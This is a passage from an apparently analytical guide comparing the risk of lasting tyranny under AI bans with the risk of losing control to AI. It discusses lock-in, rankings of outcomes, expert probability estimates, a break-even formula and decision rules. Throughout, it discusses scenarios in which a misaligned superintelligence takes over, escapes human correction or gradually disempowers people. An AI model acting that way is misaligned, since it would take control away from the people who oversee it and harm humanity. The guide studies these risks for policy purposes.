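Finnveden and colleagues also say they are mostly writing about what is feasible, not what is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would want to create an institution they couldn't later change. They are especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so through complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, though they more firmly defend a probability of at least 20%. They don't think stability is always bad, because the same methods might protect human rights or keep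 a democracy going.

However, they don't claim that permanence would take a great effort. A regime wouldn't need the whole apparatus at the start, because it could make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to become secure for a few centuries, and so on. An estimate of how long a tyranny would last should therefore account for the technology it could acquire while in power, as well as what it has at first.

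### Would a ban deprive a tyranny of the means to last?

This account strengthens MIRI's reply in Step 2, that a regime that actually banned advanced AI would lack the technology most likely to make it permanent. Such a regime may be terrible, but its leaders will die, its soldiers may refuse orders, and its neighbours may grow stronger. A superintelligence that took over would face none of these problems. So if people have to risk either tyranny or losing control to AI, they should risk tyranny, because they could later undo it.

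Supporters of a ban don't expect it to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues for banning superintelligence, says it can't, because researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or someone would get round the ban. The page also acknowledges that stopping AI permanently would probably require draconian control over what people think and do, and says a permanent stop would be a poor choice even without such control.

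The main reply to MIRI's argument, also from Step 2, is that the rulers may exempt themselves from the ban. *AGI and Lock-in* lists a ban on better AI among the tools a permanent regime might use, because the regime's own AI systems could only monitor systems no smarter than themselves. From outside, the early years of such a regime might look just like an honest ban, except that nobody could inspect the rulers' own data centres. As long as American and Chinese inspectors can enter each other's sites, an exemption is hard to keep secret. If the two governments began granting each other exemptions, or if one took over the other, the argument for a ban would be much weaker.

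Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that a regime could also last with AI well below human level in some areas, or even with the right combination of other technologies. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses two that an AI ban wouldn't cover. Life extension could keep the same leaders in office indefinitely, and reliable lie detection could help people coordinate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, lie detection could also help a regime remove anyone who wasn't a true believer. Supporters of a ban hope to use the extra time to make humans more intelligent through biotechnology, so they can't reasonably assume that biotechnology will stop advancing.

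Existing AI can read messages and pick out suspects, but people still have to make the arrests, repair the cameras and guard the palace, and some may refuse, as troops did in Moscow in 1991. Weak AI and long-lived leaders might help a regime last centuries instead of decades, but it is much harder to see how they could make it last a million years. The exemption seems the more serious worry, because it would give the regime the tool that, according to the argument, it lacks.

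We should generally expect a tyranny that grew out of a restriction to end sooner than one that grew out of unrestricted AI. People who compare "tyranny" with "loss of control" tend to miss this. The most lasting tyranny described so far is one in which only a small group has AGI, and a working ban would make that harder to establish. But a few restrictions would end with the rulers keeping the AI, and if we count harm to people in the distant future, those cases could account for most of the expected harm.

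A long ban on AI also might not lead to tyranny. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* compares such a ban to the regulation of nuclear power, which probably slowed American economic growth for 45 years but didn't cause a catastrophe, because other industries kept growing. It also quotes Alexander, who is more pessimistic and gives a world without AI at least an even chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

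### Whether people could take back control from AI

The forces that ended human tyrannies would do little against a superintelligence, because it wouldn't die or need human soldiers. Another AI might defeat it, but that AI could be just as indifferent to people.

Even a change in the ruler's goals would be less likely to help if the ruler were an AI. When Stalin and Mao died, power passed to people who wanted many of the same things as everyone else, and life improved. If an AI's goals drifted at random, they would be very unlikely to move towards human welfare, because most possible goals have nothing to do with it. Finnveden and colleagues leave open whether a world run by misaligned AI would be stable, but even an unstable one could keep changing for a million years without humans getting control back.

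Recovery is more likely if AI has taken over only part of what people depend on. Governments might remove a botnet by disconnecting large parts of the internet, though this would cause great disruption. Gradual disempowerment is easy to reverse early on, when a legislature can still tell its tax office to hire people again.

Handing decisions to AI could later become very hard to reverse, even if almost everyone wanted to. Assadi gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen to switch. But farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Any band that went back to hunting would have lost its land. Similarly, a country that took decisions back from AI might find that its companies went bankrupt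 and its army was too slow.

Assadi describes three things that might stop this kind of competition: a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or weapons that favour defence so heavily that each country can live as it likes. But Caplan fears a world government most. People who wanted to undo gradual disempowerment late in the process might have to create one, which would make a lasting tyranny more likely.

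Ord has a useful test for whether a dystopia that eventually ends is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he writes that it is one if people come out of it much more likely to collapse or go extinct than to recover. If it leaves all their chances open, he calls it a dark age.

By this test, what a regime leaves behind can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a tyranny bans both AI and alignment research for 80 years, then collapses when chips are cheap and plentiful. The people it ruled may lose control to AI within a decade. A tyranny that lasted 300 years but left behind good alignment research could do less harm in the end.

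### Four outcomes and how bad they are

When comparing AI risk with tyranny, it is better to separate extinction from futures in which humans survive but permanently lose power. "Extinction" is often used loosely for everything that could go wrong with AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine" that covers both outcomes, and notes that the name doesn't strictly fit. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways humanity could lose its potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation continues but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

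Ord sorts dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. An enforced dystopia is wanted by a few people who impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but nobody can stop, which is close to gradual disempowerment. A desired dystopia is one that most people want even though it is missing something important. A permanent ban on AI could become a desired dystopia if people came to see any further progress as wicked.

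Four outcomes cover most of the range. The first is extinction, where AI kills everyone. The second is survival without power, where people live on, perhaps comfortably, while AI decides everything important. The third is mild despotism, where people have enough to eat and can mostly say what they like, but can't remove their rulers. The fourth is a regime of mass suffering, where terror, forced labour or torture is part of ordinary life.

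A regime that had nothing to fear, and so no need for terror, might still be brutal. According to Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and only a small part of their brutality was necessary to stay in power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. With AI, rulers could safely leave people alone, but they could also pursue any project they liked without worrying about provoking a revolt, so the regime's cruelty would depend on what they wanted.

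Mild despotism and survival without power under a misaligned AI could feel much the same from day to day. But a human despot needs food, air and a habitable planet, and probably has relatives who need them too. A misaligned AI might have no reason to keep the planet fit for people, so survival under it could be less secure. On the other hand, an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to humiliate them, and some dictators have clearly enjoyed doing so.

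### How the ranking depends on who counts

**If only people alive now count,** a tyranny that lasts a million years is no worse than one that lasts a century, because nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years. Most of this step's discussion of duration then doesn't apply. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A worldwide Khmer Rouge would kill about 2 billion in four years and terrorise the rest, which is less bad than extinction unless the survivors' lives become worse than death. Mild despotism and survival without power are far less bad than either. Delay also matters a lot on this view, because a cure that arrives in 50 years does nothing for people who are dying now.

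**If everyone who might ever live counts equally,** duration matters most. Step 2 gave Huemer's figure of about 100 trillion people over another million years, and the 8 billion alive today are less than 0.01% of that. If we assume, for illustration, that a life under a permanent mild despotism is worth 70% of a free one, the despotism destroys as much value as the loss of 30 trillion lives. A thousand years in which life is worth nothing, followed by full recovery, would be equivalent to losing only about 100 billion. Many readers will find it hard to believe that the permanent mild despotism is 300 times as bad. They can take that as a reason to doubt the view, or as a sign that people are bad at imagining a million years.

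On the same view, extinction is worse than any permanent regime under which life is still worth living, because it leaves nothing, but better than one under which most lives are worse than no life. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, calls permanent global tyranny an existential risk in itself, and 80,000 Hours says it might be as bad as extinction or worse. Both are right about the cruellest regimes, but anyone who extends the comparison with extinction to every permanent tyranny is assuming that all of them would be about that cruel.

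**If preventing suffering comes first,** a regime of mass suffering is by far the worst outcome, and even a small chance of one could outweigh a large chance of extinction. The strictest form of this view ranks a quick, painless extinction above almost any future with people in it, but most people who are especially concerned about suffering would reject that ranking. A more moderate form gives extra weight to suffering but also counts death and the loss of good lives as bad.

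On this view, the treatment of AI systems matters too. If they can suffer, a government could mistreat them in vast numbers. 80,000 Hours suggests it would be easier to oppress simulated beings than people, because the rulers could reset the simulation to a point before they lost control. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* involve constantly testing, copying and resetting the minds that run the state. Finnveden and colleagues say some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. A state that treats its human subjects fairly mildly could therefore contain a great deal of suffering. So could a world run by misaligned AI, if that AI used other AI systems in the same way.

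**If AI successors could have worthwhile lives,** human extinction doesn't have to mean an empty future. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of speakers' arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who said that machines could carry Earth's life or humanity's legacy beyond Earth. One described AI as an extension of life's drive against entropy. If billions of AI systems led rich and happy lives, extinction would be much less bad for the future as a whole, though no less bad for the people it killed. It might even be better than a permanent human despotism that stopped anyone from creating such successors.

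This would work only if the AI systems were conscious and their lives were good. Assadi mentions a scenario from Bostrom in which digital minds compete so hard for work that they stop being conscious, because consciousness doesn't help them do their jobs. The universe would then be full of activity, with nobody there to enjoy it. People could also survive and deliberately create worthwhile AI successors later. So even someone who hopes for such successors has a reason to prefer a recoverable delay to an uncontrolled takeover.

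| What counts | Ranking, from worst to least bad | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only people alive now** | Extinction; mass suffering; survival without power; mild despotism | Mass suffering moves to the top if life under it is worse than death |
| **Everyone who might ever live** | Permanent mass suffering; extinction; survival without power; mild despotism | Any regime that ends in full recovery drops far below extinction |
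| **Suffering first** | Mass suffering; then whichever of the others contains most suffering | AI systems that can suffer could make a mild regime much worse |
| **AI successors as well as humans** | Permanent mass suffering; extinction without worthwhile successors; survival without power; mild despotism | Extinction could drop below permanent despotism if the successors' lives are good |

A permanent regime of mass suffering is the worst outcome in three of the four rankings, and may be the worst in the fourth. Mild despotism is not the worst in any of them. Someone who fears restriction because it could lead to tyranny therefore needs to say which kind. If a corrupt president took control of an AI agency, the result might be a mild despotism lasting twenty years. That would be a disaster, but far less bad than extinction on any of these views, unless even a quick extinction counts as a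 relief from suffering.

### Filling in the table

The last table gives some starting points for duration and leaves the judgements blank. Severity measures how bad an average year would be, on a scale where 0 is an ordinary year in a free country and 100 is as bad as nobody being alive. A figure above 100 means that life is worse than no life. Multiplying the years by the severity and dividing by 100 gives the number of good years lost. For example, a tyranny that lasts 50 years with a severity of 40 loses 20 good years, so it is as bad as 20 years with nobody alive.

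For extinction, the duration is however long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Readers who count only people alive now should enter no more than about 100 years in any row. Those who expect worthwhile AI successors can give extinction a severity below 100. If people would probably go extinct after a regime ended, as in Ord's test, the regime's row should include part of the extinction figure. It helps to fill in the table twice, under two different views of who counts, because the rows that change a lot are the ones where the disagreement is about values.

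| Outcome | What could end it | Starting point for duration | Years | Severity if mild | Severity if cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tyranny under a ban that also binds the rulers** | Foreign rivals, revolt, deaths of leaders | Decades, as in the past | | | |
| **World government without advanced AI** | Revolt, deaths of leaders | Possibly thousands of years, according to Caplan | | | |
| **Tyranny whose rulers alone have advanced AI, with or without a ban** | A rival with comparable AI, or disloyal AI | Possibly millions of years, if it dominates the world | | | |
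| **Gradual disempowerment** | Laws and votes early on; later, only worldwide cooperation or strong defences | Years if people act early; perhaps permanent if they don't | | | |
| **AI takeover with human survivors** | A breakdown of the AI, or a friendlier AI | Probably permanent | | | |
| **Extinction** | Nothing | Permanent | | 100 | 100 |

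## Step 5: Put numbers on both risks and find the break-even point

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), Caplan defends putting a percentage on the chance of a thousand-year tyranny, even though nobody can measure it and the number can look falsely precise. If someone calls two risks "serious", nobody can tell which one worries them more, but giving one 2% and the other 0.1% makes it obvious. Anyone who says 2% and then learns something relevant also has to revise the number.

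Deciding whether to adopt a restriction requires estimating the chance of tyranny and the chance of losing control to advanced AI, each with and without the restriction. Most published estimates give only one of these four numbers, and it is often unclear which one.

### Estimates of lasting tyranny

80,000 Hours estimates a roughly 0.3% chance that a regime will entrench itself over about the next century, which it gets by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, will make this technically possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

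An earlier version of the same article multiplied 10%, 3% and 1% to get about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours revised the article after feedback, and the result is now about a hundred times higher, although no single step rose more than about eightfold. The steps also changed. The second step used to require a totalitarian state to be the first to invent a decisive AI system, or the first inventor to become totalitarian, but now it only requires somebody to try.

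Even the new calculation seems to leave out one of the four routes to stable totalitarianism that 80,000 Hours describes, in which a government entrenches itself in a single large country, using technology it may have bought or stolen. Such a government wouldn't need a decisive advantage over foreign rivals, which the third step appears to require. Yet 80,000 Hours says that entrenchment in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

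The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the low total does not justify failing to resist.

Caplan's direct judgement is that a world totalitarian government has a 5% chance of emerging within the next 1,000 years and lasting for at least another 1,000. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, close to the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours. But the similarity is little evidence for either figure, because Caplan was writing in 2008 about political unification and technologies such as genetic screening and life extension, while the 80,000 Hours estimate is mostly about AI. If both are roughly right about different routes to totalitarianism, they should be added together, minus any overlap.

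Unlike most people who offer such estimates, Caplan also says how his estimate would change with circumstances. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease over the 1,000 years, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, the estimate is 3% if parents are free to choose and 10% if governments regulate extensively. These are the closest thing in print to estimates of how the risk of tyranny depends on policy, though none concerns AI.

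These numbers also let us check whether Caplan is consistent. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and the total risk is only 5%, then the chance of a single world state can't be more than 20%. But the same chapter says that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the total risk should be at least 12.5%. Perhaps Caplan was imagining a world government that left countries formally independent. The 20% fits better with his doubt, mentioned in Step 4, that anyone could set one up without a third world war. The mismatch would have been very hard to spot if he had only called the risk "serious".

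### Why multiplied guesses are fragile

Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same problem. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI, people might ban it, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier protections have failed.

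An optimist who gives each protection a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives each one 10% gets about 66%. Their ninefold disagreement about each protection's chance of failing becomes a 6,561-fold disagreement about the chance of destruction. Someone who gives each protection a 50% chance of working gets 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid without being very confident in some of the protections. That seems fair, but their method does little to show whether the risk is 6% or 60%.

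Adding steps to an estimate can also easily make a risk look small. Most people hesitate to call any one step nearly certain, so they write 50% or 70%, and ten steps at 70% multiply to less than 3%. A common mistake is to judge each step as if the world were otherwise normal. By the time a would-be dictator has the right technology and has started trying, a lot has already gone wrong, so the chance of success should be higher than it looks from today. Another common mistake is to estimate the chance of one route and treat it as the total, without adding the chances of the other routes.

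Chains are more useful for finding out what a policy would change. In the even-chance version above, only three protections remain without a ban, and the risk is 12.5%. A ban with an even chance of working cuts the risk by 6.25 points, to 6.25%. This estimate is still rough, but readers can see which assumptions it depends on, such as how likely the ban is to work.

We can do the same for tyranny. Suppose a ban doubles a would-be dictator's chance of success in the 80,000 Hours calculation, from 5% to 10%, because the dictator can use the files and inspectors it created. Suppose it also cuts the chance that permanent rule becomes technically possible from 25% to 10%, because nobody has advanced AI. The risk is then 10% × 25% × 10%, or 0.25%, slightly lower than before. These figures are made up, but they show that a restriction can help a tyrant at one step and still make a lasting tyranny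 less likely.

### Estimates of loss of control

Many more people have estimated the risk from AI itself. The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question. The question didn't specify a time frame or mention regulation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* said in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon, but researchers were still using the 2023 figures in November 2026.

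The answer depends heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine a world without restrictions, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

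Some of the people closest to the technology also give high figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is more useful than most because it is for a particular policy, but we would also need Williams's estimate with a slowdown to work out how much a slowdown helps.

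*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The answer was 10%, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. This is not independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written, including a great deal about this question.

### Two studies that asked about both dangers

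Estimates are easier to compare when they come from the same study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. The experts considered a world with no additional measures against AI risks and one with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

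Misalignment had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures and 9% with them. For power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands, the figures were 18% and 11%. Both risks fell by similar amounts, so if power centralisation were the same as tyranny, moderate regulation would reduce both dangers.

It isn't quite the same. The definition is mostly about the owners of powerful AI, so the experts weren't asked whether an AI agency might turn into a secret police. The measures were also supposed to be cheap and practical, unlike a worldwide moratorium. The description was so short that experts may have imagined quite different policies, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the two sets of figures come from partly different groups.

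The threshold for a catastrophe was also low compared with anything in Step 4. More than $100 billion in financial losses qualified, and so did "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues concede may belong in the same category as 100 million deaths rather than one million. A 17% chance of catastrophic misalignment could therefore be mostly a chance of very expensive accidents. Gradual disempowerment falls under a separate risk, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists as "loss of human agency and autonomy".

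The second study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts and skilled forecasters in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

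The same survey asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected about the same number. But the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies in the group will become authoritarian too. Some who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

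These experts think faster AI makes both dangers worse, which suggests that slowing it down might reduce both. This is probably the best survey evidence for that idea, but it is indirect. Slowing progress by having inspectors close data centres might affect democracy very differently from a slowdown that happens because the science is hard, which could occur without anyone needing new powers. A country can also become authoritarian for ten years and then recover, so a 25% chance of backsliding does not mean a 25% chance of lasting tyranny.

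### Why the figures cannot simply be compared

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80,000 Hours: 0.3%** | A regime permanently entrenches its rule | About a century | None |
| **Caplan: 5%** | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | None |
| **AI researchers, 2023: median 5%** | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | None |
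| **Hubinger: above 10%** | Extinction | A decade | None |
| **Williams: 70%** | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| **Forecasting Research Institute: 2% or 10%** | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| **Saeri and colleagues: 17% or 9%** | Misalignment causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm | By September 2030 | Without or with pragmatic measures |

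Caplan's 5% for tyranny and the researchers' 5% for loss of control in this table measure different things, so they don't show that the two outcomes are equally likely. Caplan's figure covers a thousand years and a single world government, while the researchers' has no deadline and includes any permanent disempowerment. Comparing 80,000 Hours' 0.3% with Williams's 70% would be even more misleading, because only Williams assumes that governments do nothing.

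How a disaster is defined can change its estimated probability more than disagreements about AI do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that killed over 10% of humanity by 2050, the median was 5% even with rapid progress. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as the experts' estimate of the chance of a major AI disaster.

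Loss of control can also happen without many deaths, and AI can cause many deaths without anyone losing control of it, for example if terrorists use it to design a virus. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that probability estimates should separate extinction, permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues leave out futures in which AI rules but people keep a good deal of personal freedom, so their figures don't cover everything that counts as loss of control here. By contrast, Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, which Scher and colleagues quote, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A permanent AI-run dictatorship would surely qualify, so treating the whole figure as the risk of losing control would include some of the tyranny risk.

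### The break-even rule

With all four numbers for the same period, the comparison is simple:

**Restrict if (fall in control risk × badness of losing control) is greater than (rise in tyranny risk × badness of tyranny) + other costs.**

Other downsides include delayed medicines, slower growth and the expense of enforcement. Even Caplan writes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, though he thinks people have usually overestimated the need for decisive action.

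The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that over the next century the chance of losing control is 10% without a restriction and 5% with it, while the chance of tyranny is 2% without it and 4% with it. The restriction lowers the risk of losing control by five percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by two. If we ignore its other downsides, the restriction breaks even when tyranny is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad should support the restriction, and someone who thinks it is three times as bad should oppose it.

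Now suppose the restriction needs much broader powers and raises the chance of tyranny from 2% to 12%. That adds ten percentage points, so the break-even ratio is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. The restriction is then worthwhile only if tyranny is less than half as bad as losing control.

If a restriction also lowers the chance of tyranny, say from 2% to 1% because it stops anyone from using AI to seize power, we don't need to decide which disaster is worse. The only remaining objection is the restriction's other drawbacks. A badly enforced ban could raise both risks.

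| Illustrative case | Control risk | Tyranny risk | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited powers** | 10% → 5% | 2% → 4% | 2.5 |
| **Limited powers, with other costs as bad as one point of control risk** | 10% → 5% | 2% → 4% | 2 |
| **Broad powers** | 10% → 5% | 2% → 12% | 0.5 |
| **Restriction that also prevents seizures of power** | 10% → 5% | 2% → 1% | Not needed: better on both |
| **Badly enforced ban** | 10% → 11% | 2% → 4% | Not needed: worse on both |

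We can now compare the break-even ratios with the badness figures from Step 4. For someone who counts only people alive now and treats losing control as extinction, losing control means losing about 100 good years. The 50-year tyranny in Step 4's example loses 20 good years, so it is 0.2 times as bad. That is below the lower of the two break-even ratios, 0.5 for broad powers, so this person should support both restrictions. Someone who counts all future people and expects a permanent tyranny three times as bad as extinction should oppose both.

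But few people should expect every tyranny to be permanent. If only one in ten is, and the others end within a century or so, the average tyranny in the second person's view is about 0.3 times as bad as extinction, and both restrictions pass. The probability and the badness used in the rule have to describe the same kind of tyranny. A common mistake is to combine the probability of any dictatorship with the badness of a permanent one.

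The simple rule also assumes that tyranny is equally bad with or without the restriction. But a working ban would keep a regime from getting the AI it needs to last (Step 4), so tyranny under the restriction may be less bad. Suppose it is on average only a quarter as bad. In the first example, the restriction raises the probability of tyranny from 2% to 4%, but the expected harm from tyranny falls by half, since 4% × ¼ is 1%. If the rulers could exempt themselves from the ban, tyranny under the restriction might be worse on average, and the restriction would then increase the expected harm.

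### Which number matters most

The rule depends on how much a policy would change the chance of an AI disaster. The total chance, sometimes called p(doom), doesn't settle what to do, though people often argue as if it did. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks a restriction would only reduce it to 49% has less reason to support the restriction than someone who expects it to cut the risk from 10% to 5%, even if the first person is much more frightened.

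Halving the rise in tyranny risk changes the break-even ratio as much as doubling the fall in control risk, but the rise in tyranny risk is far more uncertain. Suppose the fall in control risk is still five points, and a restriction doubles the chance of lasting tyranny from the level that 80,000 Hours estimated. The break-even ratio is then about 1,700 with the earlier version of its calculation, which makes almost any restriction that works look worthwhile, and 16 with the revised version. Caplan's estimate of the risk of tyranny is almost 25 points higher for a world with a single state than for one whose countries don't merge. If a restriction raised the risk by that much, the ratio would be 0.2.

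| Rise in tyranny risk | Where it comes from | Break-even ratio if control risk falls 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| **0.003 points** | Doubling 80,000 Hours' earlier figure | About 1,700 |
| **0.3 points** | Doubling its revised figure | 16 |
| **2 points** | The first illustrative case | 2.5 |
| **24.9 points** | Caplan's figures for no fall in the number of countries and for a single state | 0.2 |

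The last row is too pessimistic for any proposal in Step 1, because none of them would merge the world's countries and Caplan's figures cover a much longer period. His figures may also exaggerate the effect of merging, because a single world state might have formed through conquest, possibly by someone who was already a tyrant. The first row is probably too optimistic. Even without those two rows, the ratio varies by a factor of more than six.

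Disagreements about control risk also make a large difference to the break-even ratio, but a much smaller one than the table shows. If a restriction halved control risk and raised tyranny risk by two points, control risk would fall by 2.5 points for someone who starts from the researchers' median of 5%, giving a break-even ratio of 1.25. For someone who starts from Irving's 50%, it would fall by 25 points, giving a ratio of 12.5.

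The severity of a tyranny matters nearly as much as its likelihood, mainly because people disagree about what share of tyrannies would be permanent. For anyone who counts future people, lowering the estimated share from one in ten to one in a thousand makes the average tyranny about a hundred times less bad, provided the others end in full recovery.

These are also the questions researchers have studied least. They have run several surveys on extinction from AI, but nobody seems to have asked a large group of experts how likely a lasting tyranny is with and without a particular AI law. A useful survey would describe one policy from Step 1 in a paragraph, name one period, and ask each respondent for all four probabilities and how long they expect any tyranny to last. Until somebody runs it, estimates of the rise in tyranny risk will mostly be guesses. Step 6 covers how to decide when the numbers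 are this unreliable.

### Signs of motivated numbers

With this much uncertainty, people can easily choose numbers that support what they already wanted to do. They often do this without being dishonest, by checking the figures they dislike more carefully than the ones they like.

One sign is breaking one risk into many steps but giving the other a single overall figure. A defender of restriction might say that tyranny requires five unlikely events, then put the chance of losing control at 20% without listing the events that would require. An opponent might do the reverse. This is why Steps 2 and 3 divided every route into five links.

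The choice of statistic can also change the impression readers get. The 2023 survey has a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. To argue for their agreement, Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. An opponent could use the same answers to say that 62% put the chance below 10%. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who sees only one will get the wrong impression.

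People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a number. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it can't serve as the risk that remains after governments regulate. Caplan's 25% applies only if one country is left in the world, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from a national licensing law.

Small probabilities need the same treatment on both sides. In a post on Econlib, Caplan admits that he sleeps soundly despite the risk that campaigns to stop climate change or asteroid strikes could lead to a totalitarian state, and adds that no sensible person worries about a one-in-a-million threat to their own life. But he also calculates that exposing seven billion people to such a threat has an expected cost of $70 billion, at $10 million a life. A risk too small to worry one person can still matter a great deal for policy, whether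 the risk is permanent tyranny or extinction, as noted in Step 2 about Huemer's argument.

An estimate that never changes is also suspicious. The break-ins of July 2026 should have at least slightly raised most people's estimate of the chance that companies lose track of what their models are doing. The order that cut off Claude Fable 5 should have raised their estimate of the chance that officials use broad powers abruptly. Anyone who raised only one of these estimates has reason to ask why.

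It helps to write down all four probabilities, and how bad each outcome would be, before calculating anything. If an input starts to seem wrong only after the calculation gives an unwelcome answer, it may really be wrong. But it should have seemed wrong beforehand, so the other inputs deserve a second look too.

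## Step 6: Choose a decision rule for unreliable numbers

Two people can agree on every number in Step 5 and still disagree about what a government should do, because they use different decision rules. One wants the policy that does best on average, while the other wants the policy whose worst result is least terrible, even if it does a little worse on average. The choice of rule matters more when people trust the numbers less.

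Some of the numbers may be impossible to get. In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within the next 50 years, offers 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as possible answers, and sees no basis for picking one. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. Experiments don't yet supply those probabilities. Uuk and colleagues found only limited evidence for loss of control in the review discussed in Step 3, but they say this doesn't excuse inaction when the harm might be irreversible, and they recommend steady investment in better tests. Their recommendation is sensible, but a legislature may have to vote before the tests are ready.

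### Four rules

A sensible first step is to discard any dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as good whatever the truth turns out to be, and better in at least one case. This would eliminate the badly enforced ban in Step 5, which raised both risks. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, almost all researchers agree on discarding dominated options, but they disagree on how to choose among the rest. Decision theory has no proof that one rule is more intelligent than the others.

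The **highest expected value** rule multiplies how bad each outcome is by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the least expected harm. The break-even rule in Step 5 works this way. This approach uses everything people think they know, and good and bad luck tend to even out over many small decisions. But humanity may only get to decide about superintelligence once, and the rule depends on someone estimating the probabilities.

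Under the **best worst case** rule, you choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, imagines a choice between two gambles. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second looks much better. But if you knew that the chance of getting shot was one in ten million, you might well prefer the first.

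**Smallest maximum regret.** Regret is how much worse your choice turns out than the best choice you could have made had you known the truth. Under this rule, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951 because he found the worst-case rule too pessimistic. Unlike that rule, it counts missed opportunities as well as disasters.

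**Rights as limits.** This rule forbids some acts regardless of the calculated risks. A government that accepts a right to a fair trial may not lock up AI researchers without one, even if that would make extinction less likely. The rule only removes options, so a government still needs one of the other rules to choose among the rest.

### If nobody knows whether alignment is hard

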